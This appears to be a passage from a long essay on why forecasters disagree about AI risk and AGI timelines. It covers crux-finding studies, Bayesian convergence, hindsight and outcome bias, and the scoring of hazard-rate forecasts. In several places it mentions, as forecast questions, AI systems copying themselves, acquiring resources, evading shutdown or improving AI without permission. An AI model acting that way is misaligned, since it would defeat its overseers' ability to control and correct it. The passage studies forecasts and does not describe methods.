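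The study also gives that number as a percentage of the most any question could achieve, which is the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 25%, a reliable answer would be worth 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of that maximum. That was typical of the concerned group, whose median participant got 5.3% from their own best question. The median sceptic got 9.5%, but of a much smaller maximum, because someone who is already nearly certain of the answer would learn little from having it confirmed.

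The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and need not average out as a single forecaster's would.

| Question, resolving by about 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
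| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

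Each camp's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The participants seem to have reasoned that if people they trusted became more or less worried, there would be a good reason for it, so they probably weren't planning just to follow the crowd. But such questions are nearly useless for settling a dispute because they don't specify what that reason would be. They also worked badly across camps, and the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their view at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried.

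Some milestones that dominate public arguments did no better. The coding question closely resembles one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, yet both camps thought it likely to resolve yes, and the answer would not have changed the median sceptic's view. Faster US growth would not have changed the median view in either camp. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, or thought 4% growth was too close to past booms to be surprising.

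Simple arithmetic partly explains why the sceptics move so little. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their average later estimate would then be higher than their current one. The concerned participants are less constrained. Someone at 20% can coherently think they have up to an 81% chance of falling to 1%, provided they expect to be certain of catastrophe otherwise. So when the two sides imagine near-term evidence bringing them together, they will usually imagine it making the concerned side less worried.

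### Whether an answer closes the gap

A question can matter to both people and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how far an answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. If their beliefs are a and b, the distance between them is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a),

and the value of discrimination is

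VOD = G now − [P(C) × G if C happens + P(not C) × G if it doesn't].

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. They should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative.

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair here were Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose forecast was 22.9% (both aliases). Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, for a compromise of 22.2%. If the evaluators found this, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.

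Resolving the strongest near-term crux found in two months of work should, on average, reduce the gap between the two sides by about one point from 22.7. On the logarithmic scale, the expected reduction is 5.35%. The study applies this percentage to the gap in points and reports a fall to 21.48, while averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7.

Most of the expected convergence comes from Yael being reassured as years pass without the dangerous finding, rather than from the two meeting in the middle. If the finding came, they would disagree more than they do now.

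The example also shows that two people who agree on how likely a near-term finding is can't expect it to narrow the gap between them, measured in points, however much the finding matters to each of them. Each person's average later belief equals their present belief, so the average difference between them equals the present difference. Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. The expected gap between them stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability for the finding and falls to about 20.9 using Blake's. All of the expected narrowing comes from that disagreement.

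The most likely answer to some questions would widen the gap between the camps. Riley, a concerned participant, has an estimate of 30%, which would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their own estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gives the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gives them 1%. The most probable outcome is therefore that they don't, and the gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 34.

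### Better questions from longer interviews

The institute's researchers had also tried a different way of finding questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if an event happened, so the answers formed a branching tree. The team wrote 75 questions from these interviews and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their beliefs.

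They compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in forty (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but there were too few questions and forecasters for that difference to be statistically significant.

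The popular questions were worth very little. A question about whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, the subject of a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, was worth 0.27% of a crystal ball. A question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence was worth 0.14%. By comparison, the best interview question, which asks whether AI will have caused large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, was worth 6.3%. One about AI systems restricting people's finances, movement or votes by 2030 was worth 3.6%.

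The study shows that a question's popularity is a bad guide to whether it matters to a larger dispute, and that careful interviewing can find much better questions. It doesn't show that the Turing test or parity with humans is a poor test of timelines. The forecasters were judging how informative each event would be about extinction, and a milestone can be strong evidence about the speed of progress but weak evidence about extinction.

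The study by McCaslin and colleagues is weaker evidence that better questions will produce agreement. They compared the questions using only superforecasters, who were fairly sceptical, and a question that shifts sceptics' views may shift other people's even further. The method is also laborious, since it took more than 20 interviews and many hours of question writing.

### Two camps that expect similar years

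The clearest example from the timelines dispute is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk that the *AI 2027* team wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, where Thomas Larsen, Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days trying to find near-term points on which the camps strongly disagreed. According to the essay, they failed, to everyone's surprise.

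The essay explains the failure through what it calls strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that until such a system exists, AI will behave much like a normal technology. They expect its use to spread gradually, and when it automates one part of a job, they expect another part to hold up the work. They also agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

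They therefore made many of the same predictions. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with most people still in work and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently. Neither high test scores nor embarrassing mistakes would therefore help decide between their views.

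The disagreement is about later developments. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training larger models in a laboratory can't produce strong AGI, because strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, and gaining that experience would limit the pace of development. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 more years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect automated AI research to remove most such limits, and thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

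This fits the arithmetic of Blake and Yael. If both camps give near-term events the same probabilities, those events can't be expected to bring them closer. But people can agree that something "probably won't happen" and still give it very different probabilities. When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, and the other two gave 2033 and 2035. Someone with a median of 2030 might reasonably give 35% to its arrival before 2029, and someone who expects decades of gradual change might give 2%. Both would say it probably won't arrive by then, yet its arrival would favour the first person's view by more than 17 to 1. The essay gives no probability for Narayanan and Kapoor, so readers can't tell how far apart the two camps' probabilities are.

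The overlap has also shrunk. By November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues thought that an AI system able to replace the world's best AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Nothing Narayanan and Kapoor have written suggests that they agree. The search of 2025 may therefore have failed because the dates that mattered were still far away. As the early dates approach, even people who disagree mainly about the distant future will start to disagree about what will happen in the next year.

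Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. Few people in such disputes commit themselves so clearly. They did leave themselves some room, because they consider strong AGI a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they think their framework could survive a slower route to it. The two camps are now working on measures that might distinguish between their predicted futures sooner.

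### What probability theory predicts

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about when people who see the same evidence should end up agreeing. If two people watch the same events for long enough, their forecasts of future events will almost certainly become nearly identical, even if they began with very different beliefs. The theorem requires that both update by the rules of probability and that neither assigns zero probability to something the other considers possible.

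Participants in the timelines dispute could plausibly roughly meet these conditions. Even Claire's probability is above zero. But the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement will take. Moving from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take evidence that multiplied the odds by about 208. Moving from Claire's probability to 20% would take about 28 successive pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds.

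The theorem also concerns forecasts of what people will observe, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about the explanation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed how easily this can happen. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) recounts, people who are certain what evidence each possible truth would produce will come to agree, provided that the evidence is enough to distinguish the possibilities. If they are even slightly unsure what evidence each would produce, their disagreement can last forever.

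In a version of their example, Carla and Dan want to know whether AI research has entered a feedback loop, and they count the months that bring a major advance. Carla expects advances in 80% of months if there is a loop and 20% if there isn't. Dan expects 60% and 40%. Suppose advances keep arriving in 80% of months. If Carla and Dan are certain of their figures, both will eventually become sure that there is a loop, although Dan will take longer.

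Now suppose Carla and Dan each have a 1% doubt about their assumptions. Each thinks there is a 99% chance that the true rate lies within five points of the figure they expected, and a 1% chance that it could be anything from zero to 100%. After many years, both know that the rate is 80%. On Carla's assumptions, this rate is 991 times as probable with a loop as without one, so she becomes nearly certain that there is a loop. Dan didn't expect 80% in either case. His 1% doubt makes it equally probable with and without a loop, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he keeps his original belief. If the rate had been 60%, Dan would have become convinced and Carla would have kept her original belief.

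Both would forecast an 80% chance of an advance next month, as Blackwell and Dubins predict, and they would tie in a tournament that scored those forecasts. Yet they would never agree about the loop. The example depends on the form of Dan's doubt, because he would move toward Carla's view if he thought an unexpectedly high rate was more likely with a loop.

People disagree about what AI evidence means. The 2023 participants estimated the chance that world output would, in some year before 2071, be at least 15% above its previous peak, which would be a dramatic acceleration. The median concerned participant gave this 43% and the median sceptic 2%, so the outcome would be strong evidence about the speed of progress. But if it happened, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would be as worried as before. Some thought such growth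 would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Readers of METR's November 2026 report likewise disagreed about whether Anthropic's faster progress came from feedback or from spending on computing power.

People who agree on what the evidence means will still tend to expect it to persuade the other side. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that, under standard conditions, a person expects more informative evidence to bring someone else's average belief closer to her own current belief. Suppose Anne thinks a feedback loop is 80% likely and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. They agree that a test will come out positive 70% of the time if there is a loop and 30% of the time if there isn't. Bob will rise to 36.8% after a positive result and fall to 9.7% after a negative one. Anne thinks a positive result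 is 62% likely, so she expects Bob to end up at 26.5% on average. Bob thinks a positive result is only 38% likely, so he expects to stay at 20% on average and Anne to fall from 80% to 73.5%.

So each of them can honestly call for more tests and expect to gain from them, and an onlooker can infer little from a person's eagerness for evidence about whether that person is right. Similarly, in the 2023 study, the median sceptic expected to learn very little from METR's possible finding about self-copying AI, partly because they thought it so unlikely. When the researchers combined the sceptics' own conditional beliefs with the concerned group's higher probability of the finding, the sceptics' value of information became about 120 times as large, so from the concerned group's perspective, the sceptics seemed to have much more to learn than they expected.

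Evidence can still help. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that a person who correctly understands how the evidence arises will not, on average, lose confidence in the truth. If there is a feedback loop, Bob's belief after the test will average 28.7% and Anne's will average 82.2%. Both move toward the truth, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 53.5. With enough independent tests of this kind, they would agree. The pessimistic theorem applies when people understand the tests differently.

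### The cruxes nobody thought of

One reply is that these studies tested only the questions people came up with. Two months is a short time to search for a decisive test, and physicists have sometimes needed decades to find one. McCaslin and colleagues' results support this objection, since better interviewing produced a ninefold improvement over already popular questions. Someone may improve on their questions by as much again.

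The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that better cruxes may exist and has asked readers to suggest them. It also argues that a single question is unlikely to remove much of a large disagreement, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. This overlooks the fact that a perfect crux is possible when two people already disagree about the near future almost as much as they do about the distant one. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair who put extinction at 1% and 40%, and who agree that it is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Learning whether the transformation happened would remove 99% of their disagreement, but one of them already gives it a 1% chance and the other 44%. The 2023 participants mostly didn't disagree this much about the near future.

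The focus on medians also hides some stronger cruxes. Flint, a sceptic, gave METR's finding a 1% chance, and Riley gave it 55%. The answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. For other pairs, the same question would make no difference or would increase the disagreement. A public dispute involves thousands of pairs, so a result could reduce disagreement among many people without reducing it between the best-known opponents.

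Several events together could also have a larger effect than any one of them. The study didn't measure what participants would believe if, for example, AI both learned to evade shutdown and started writing better AI without permission. Adding the separate effects would be wrong because the two events would probably happen together, but the combined effect could still be much larger than 5%.

There is also good reason to doubt the participants' forecasts of their own reactions. The concerned group mostly said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three members lowered their forecasts during the study because of the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk. Another question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37%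 if this happened. When the group spent about an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's initial estimate. With eleven people in each camp, small changes of this kind can reorder much of the ranking.

These errors could go in either direction, so they don't show that near-term evidence will be more persuasive than the study suggests. People who are bad at predicting their own reactions might change their minds when a real event shocks them, or find reasons to keep a belief they had said they would abandon. Most of the questions resolve by the end of 2030, and the institute can then compare the beliefs participants predicted with the ones they hold. It will also learn which camp forecast the 2020s more accurately, though it has left open how much that should increase anyone's trust in the same camp's forecasts about 2100.

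## The case that hindsight distorts verdicts on forecasts

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also tend to rate a decision by its result even when the result was a matter of luck, which is called outcome bias. Both sides in the timelines dispute expect a later judge, perhaps in 2035, to look at what happened and say who saw it coming. These biases may keep that judge from being impartial, and they don't always favor the side that turned out to be right.

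### Known outcomes look likelier

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975. In the first, reprinted in his *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

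Students who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% and a Gurkha victory at 21.3%. Those who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, those who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

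The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People may judge METR's November 2026 report in a similar way. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, they will see the report as an obvious warning, and if it doesn't, they will see Anthropic's redactions as an obvious reason to have ignored it.

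People can be right to raise a probability after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the next ball is blue, the estimate should rise. Someone who began by thinking every mix was equally likely should raise it to 57%.

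Fischhoff's other two experiments rule out this excuse. In one, he told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their answers were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't been told the outcome. Of the 94, those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

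A later judge of AI forecasts will face much the same task whenever a forecaster gave no probability. Suppose that strong AGI arrives before 2029, and that one view had implied a 35% chance of this and another 2%. A judge who adds 8.7 points to both will estimate 43.7% and 10.7%, which shrinks the likelihood ratio from more than 17 to about 4. This helps the side whose view implied 2%, because the judge finds it easier to believe that this view allowed for what happened. The judge would not have to guess if both sides had written down their probabilities.

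### Misremembered predictions

In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for his trip to the Soviet Union that May. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates.

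For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed hadn't happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, which could easily be chance.

These errors hid many of the surprises from the students. The students believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened. Yet they remembered giving very few of the events that happened a chance below 30%. People who remember their forecasts this way have little reason to change how they forecast.

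Making a prediction didn't seem to protect people's memory of what they had thought. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said, and found much the same bias. Tetlock found that political experts also remembered giving the outcomes that occurred higher probabilities than they had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the Nixon study in a text on intelligence analysis, and remarks that analysts rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

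### How large and how reliable the effect is

Researchers usually report such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. At d = 0.4, if one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't are chosen at random, the person who knows will rate the outcome as more likely about 61% of the time. At d = 1, this rises to 76%.

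Hindsight bias is typically modest in size. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35.

Recent replications have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of d = 0.60. But FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failed replications, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). Because so many earlier studies found the bias, these failures cast more doubt on its size than on its existence.

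Knowing a result can also distort expectations about the future. In a 1977 study, people who learned the first result of an experiment were more confident that a repeat would give the same result than people who only imagined that first result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues replicated this with 608 people, with an effect size of d = 0.40. Someone who hears that AI progress has doubled in speed may therefore be more confident that the new pace will continue than they would have predicted beforehand.

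### Three separate mistakes

In a 2012 review, the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into misremembering what one predicted, believing the outcome was inevitable, and believing it was foreseeable. AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad can illustrate all three.

Someone who privately gave an outcome a 10% chance in 2022 may now remember saying 30%. They will think they were roughly right and learn nothing from their surprise.

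Both systems that won gold in 2025 scored exactly the minimum for it, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Another person may still look back at years of rising test scores and conclude that gold was bound to come that year.

A third person may say that Christiano should have seen it coming when he gave it 8%. The record from 2022 only partly supports this. His 8% was well below the probability in one market, even after a sceptical trader pushed it down to 40%, but informed people disagreed widely and none of them could have been sure.

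An outcome can be inevitable without being foreseeable. Suppose today's AI methods have a flaw that nobody can detect yet but that will inevitably stop progress in 2028. A historian who later discovers the flaw could explain why progress had to stop. That explanation would count against Kokotajlo's account of how AI develops, but it wouldn't show that he reasoned badly in 2026. Later judges will often want to assess a forecaster's account and reasoning together, and a good explanation of what happened makes it tempting to blame whoever failed to predict it.

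### Good decisions with bad results

Even a judge who remembers everything correctly may rate a decision lower because of bad luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students knew the risk in both cases, so his death was not evidence about whether the doctor had been right to operate. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings had still depended on the outcome.

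In another of their experiments, students imagined a classmate drawing a card from one of two decks. The student and the classmate would each win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that suggested the unknown deck had plenty more red cards, but it was sensible if the first card was black. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, although this classmate had made the better choice.

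*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online and found a larger effect. Each person saw only one outcome, and the effect size (d) was between 0.77 and 1.1. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, d was still 0.64, though the plausible range was 0.21 to 1.08.

Baron and Hershey point out that a judge can still learn something about a decision from its result when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. This is usually the case with AI forecasts, because nobody can look up the right probability of a milestone the way the students could look up the risk of surgery.

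Suppose that a skilled forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time and an unskilled forecaster's come true half the time. If a judge thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either, one failed prediction should lower the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 50% to 29% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5)), and one success should raise it to 62%. A judge who concludes from a single miss that the forecaster is a fool gives the result too much weight, but a forecaster who dismisses every criticism of a miss as "outcome bias" is also wrong, because a miss is some evidence against skill.

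### What forecasters say after a miss

Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds much less than they should have by their own earlier estimates. For some questions, he had asked them in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. The ratio of these two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, determines how far each expert should have shifted confidence between the two views after learning the outcome. *Expert Political Judgment* lists the defences the experts used, each of which is sometimes a good argument.

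One defence is that the timing was slightly off. Amodei could say this of his prediction about AI-written code, since even Narayanan accepts that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. The defence is fair if the question is where programming was heading, especially if the forecaster had given later dates substantial probability. It doesn't help anyone who planned around the six months Amodei named. Forecasters can also keep using it indefinitely if they never say how late would be too late.

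Other forecasters defend a failed prediction by saying that it almost came true. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system finished one point short of Olympiad gold, so someone who had predicted gold that year could reasonably say this, although the system took more time than contestants are allowed. The defence needs an independent measure of how close the outcome came. It should also apply to successful forecasts, so anyone who excuses the 2024 prediction because of one point should accept that a forecast of gold in 2025 only just came true, with a score exactly at the gold cutoff.

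Forecasters also blame missed predictions on outside shocks. The AI Futures Project said in advance that its dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments halted AI training in 2027, its forecasts for that year would be untested rather than wrong. A shortage of electricity would be a much weaker excuse, because the two camps disagree about whether such obstacles will hold AI back. A forecaster who treats every obstacle as a shock assumes the answer to that dispute.

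Forecasters whose warnings don't come true often say they made the right mistake. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. Someone who put the chance at 10% was therefore reasonable to support the measure, even if the loss never comes. But this doesn't justify exaggerating the probability. If they believed 10% and announced 60% to get attention, they made a bad forecast, even if the measure was worth buying.

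Unlikely things do happen, as some experts reply, but a forecaster who uses this defense for three independent events, each of which they gave a 10% chance, is claiming a one-in-a-thousand run of luck. Others say that the world is too chaotic to predict, but if so, it was already too chaotic when they made the forecast, and their probabilities should have reflected that.

All of these defences are more convincing when the forecaster stated them beforehand. An exception stated in advance narrows the forecast, and critics can ask how likely the exception is. A forecaster who looks for an excuse afterwards gives up nothing and will nearly always find one. Suppose twenty different shocks, from a war to a chip shortage, could each plausibly excuse a missed AI forecast, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one happens that year is 88%. So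 when a forecaster can point to a shock, a judge learns very little about whether the forecast would otherwise have come true.

### What reduces these biases

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps. When Fischhoff did so, the average error fell from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Later warnings about hindsight bias have had no clear effect either.

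If people look up a written forecast, they won't misremember what it predicted. Recording the reasons also helps, because a later judge can then see which facts seemed important before the result made some of them stand out. But a written record won't stop people from thinking that the result was inevitable.

The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to consider how things could have turned out differently. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Those who learned the supposed answer tended to think they would have found it likely all along, but the bias was smaller among those who first had to write down a reason for each diagnosis. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have gone differently made hindsight bias worse, apparently because people who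 struggled to think of ten concluded that there weren't many.

Seeing both results may also reduce outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students rated the same decision with a good result and with a bad one. For the heart operation, the effect size (d) was between 0.21 and 0.53, compared with 0.77 to 1.1 when Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one result. The gap is only suggestive, because the two studies used different kinds of people and calculated d differently. Some of the students also said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Still, a judge of AI forecasts could easily use the same method by asking how they would rate the same forecast if events had gone the other way.

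Graders who don't know how a forecast turned out can't be influenced by the result, and a study in medicine gives some idea of how much difference this could make. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had come to harm. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with the same description of the care. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

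Blind grading is harder for AI timelines because everyone in 2035 will know whether AI took over AI research, so graders would have to do the work early. A panel could grade the reasoning in *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* and publish the grades before the end of 2027, though its members would already know how the first years had gone. They could also give high grades to persuasive arguments for wrong forecasts. A panel that read only the reasoning of Tetlock's experts might have graded many of them highly.

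## Why passing years test short and long timelines unequally

If AI has not taken over AI research by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo and his colleagues will have to explain why. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may have nothing to explain for another twenty years. The dates predicted by short timelines arrive first, and only the arrival of AGI can contradict a long timeline before its predicted date. So even a judge with no hindsight bias may see short timelines miss their dates over the next decade while long ones look safe.

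### Two forecasters and a run of quiet years

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. Suppose forecaster A puts the hazard rate for AGI at 20% every year, and forecaster B puts it at 3%. A's probability that AGI hasn't arrived after n years is 0.8^n, which falls below half soon after three years. B's is 0.97^n, which takes nearly 23 years to fall that far. Newspapers would report these forecasts as "AGI in three years" and "AGI in 23 years".

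An onlooker starts out trusting A and B equally. A gave the first year an 80% chance of passing without AGI, and B gave it 97%, so each year without AGI multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.80/0.97, or about 0.82. The onlooker's confidence in A falls from 50% to 45% after one such year and to 28% after five. The odds against A reach 20 to 1 after sixteen years.

If AGI arrives in year one, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.03, so the onlooker should favour A by 6.7 to 1. It would take nearly ten years without AGI to cancel that out. If AGI arrives in year six, to which A gave a probability of 6.6% (0.8^5 × 0.20) and B gave 2.6% (0.97^5 × 0.03), the onlooker should still favour A by about 2.5 to 1, even though A's headline date would be three years in the past and many people would have stopped listening. Arrival favours A through year ten and B from year eleven, though at first only barely.

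Scoring the full distributions treats A and B fairly. The onlooker starts out giving AGI an 11.5% chance of arriving in year one, the average of A's 20% and B's 3%. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the onlooker's confidence in A slips from 50% to 45%, and if it does, that confidence jumps to 87%. The small loss is much more likely than the large gain, but weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average exactly 50%, the same as the onlooker's starting confidence.

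Headline dates are a much less fair test. Even if A's hazard rate is exactly right, AGI has a 51% chance of not arriving by the end of year three. If it doesn't, anyone who judges by the date will call A wrong, but B can't fail that test for another twenty years.

### Narrow forecasts and moving dates

A's forecast stays plausible after years without AGI because it is broad. A narrower forecast with the same median year might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in year one, 20% in year two, 50% in year three, 20% in year four, 4% in year five and 1% after that. The table compares both versions of A's forecast with B's, again starting from even odds.

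| What happens | A's forecast is broad | A's forecast is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Three quiet years | 36% confidence in A | 22% confidence in A |
| Five quiet years | 28% confidence in A | 1% confidence in A |
| AGI arrives in year one | 6.7 to 1 for A | 1.7 to 1 for A |
| AGI arrives in year three | 4.5 to 1 for A | 18 to 1 for A |
| AGI arrives in year six | 2.5 to 1 for A | at least 2.6 to 1 for B |

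Arrival in year six is good evidence for the broad forecast and equally good evidence against the narrow one, although both would have been reported with the same headline. Critics are right to hold forecasters to a date if those forecasters put nearly all their probability on it, but critics can't tell whether they did from the date alone.

The median of the broad forecast is always about three years away. At the start, A's median is year three. After three years without the event, it is year six, even though A hasn't changed any belief about the hazard rate.

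A forecaster who learns from the quiet years will move the date even further. Someone who starts out thinking A's and B's hazard rates are equally likely to be right has a median of about seven years. After five quiet years, this person gives A's rate only a 28% chance of being right, and the median is another 13 years away, so it has moved from year seven to year 18. Probability theory requires this shift, even though it looks like an evasion.

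Forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past medians for AGI. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018. It fell to 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022, then rose to 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 in January 2026. Most of the movement was towards earlier dates, which doesn't fit the popular picture of forecasters who keep postponing their predictions.

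From December 2022 to January 2026, though, Kokotajlo's median date did recede, from about four and a half years away to about five. He kept it at 2027 until January 2025, when it was about two and a half years away, and then moved it later several times within a year, whereas A's would slide steadily. He may have been responding carefully to evidence, or he may have been putting the date off whenever it got close. To find out which, a judge would need the probabilities he gave to 2023, 2024 and 2025, and would have to score each forecast for the time he held it.

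Judges can favour the wrong forecaster if they score only the original forecasts or only the latest ones. Suppose that after five quiet years A lowers their hazard rate to 10%, while B, impressed by recent progress, raises theirs to 5%. AGI then arrives in year six. A wins by 2 to 1 on the latest forecasts, and by 2.5 to 1 if the original forecasts are scored over all six years. But if each forecast is scored for the years it was held, the five quiet years multiply the odds on A by 0.38 and AGI's arrival multiplies them by 2. The product is 0.76, so the whole record favours B by about 1.3 to 1.

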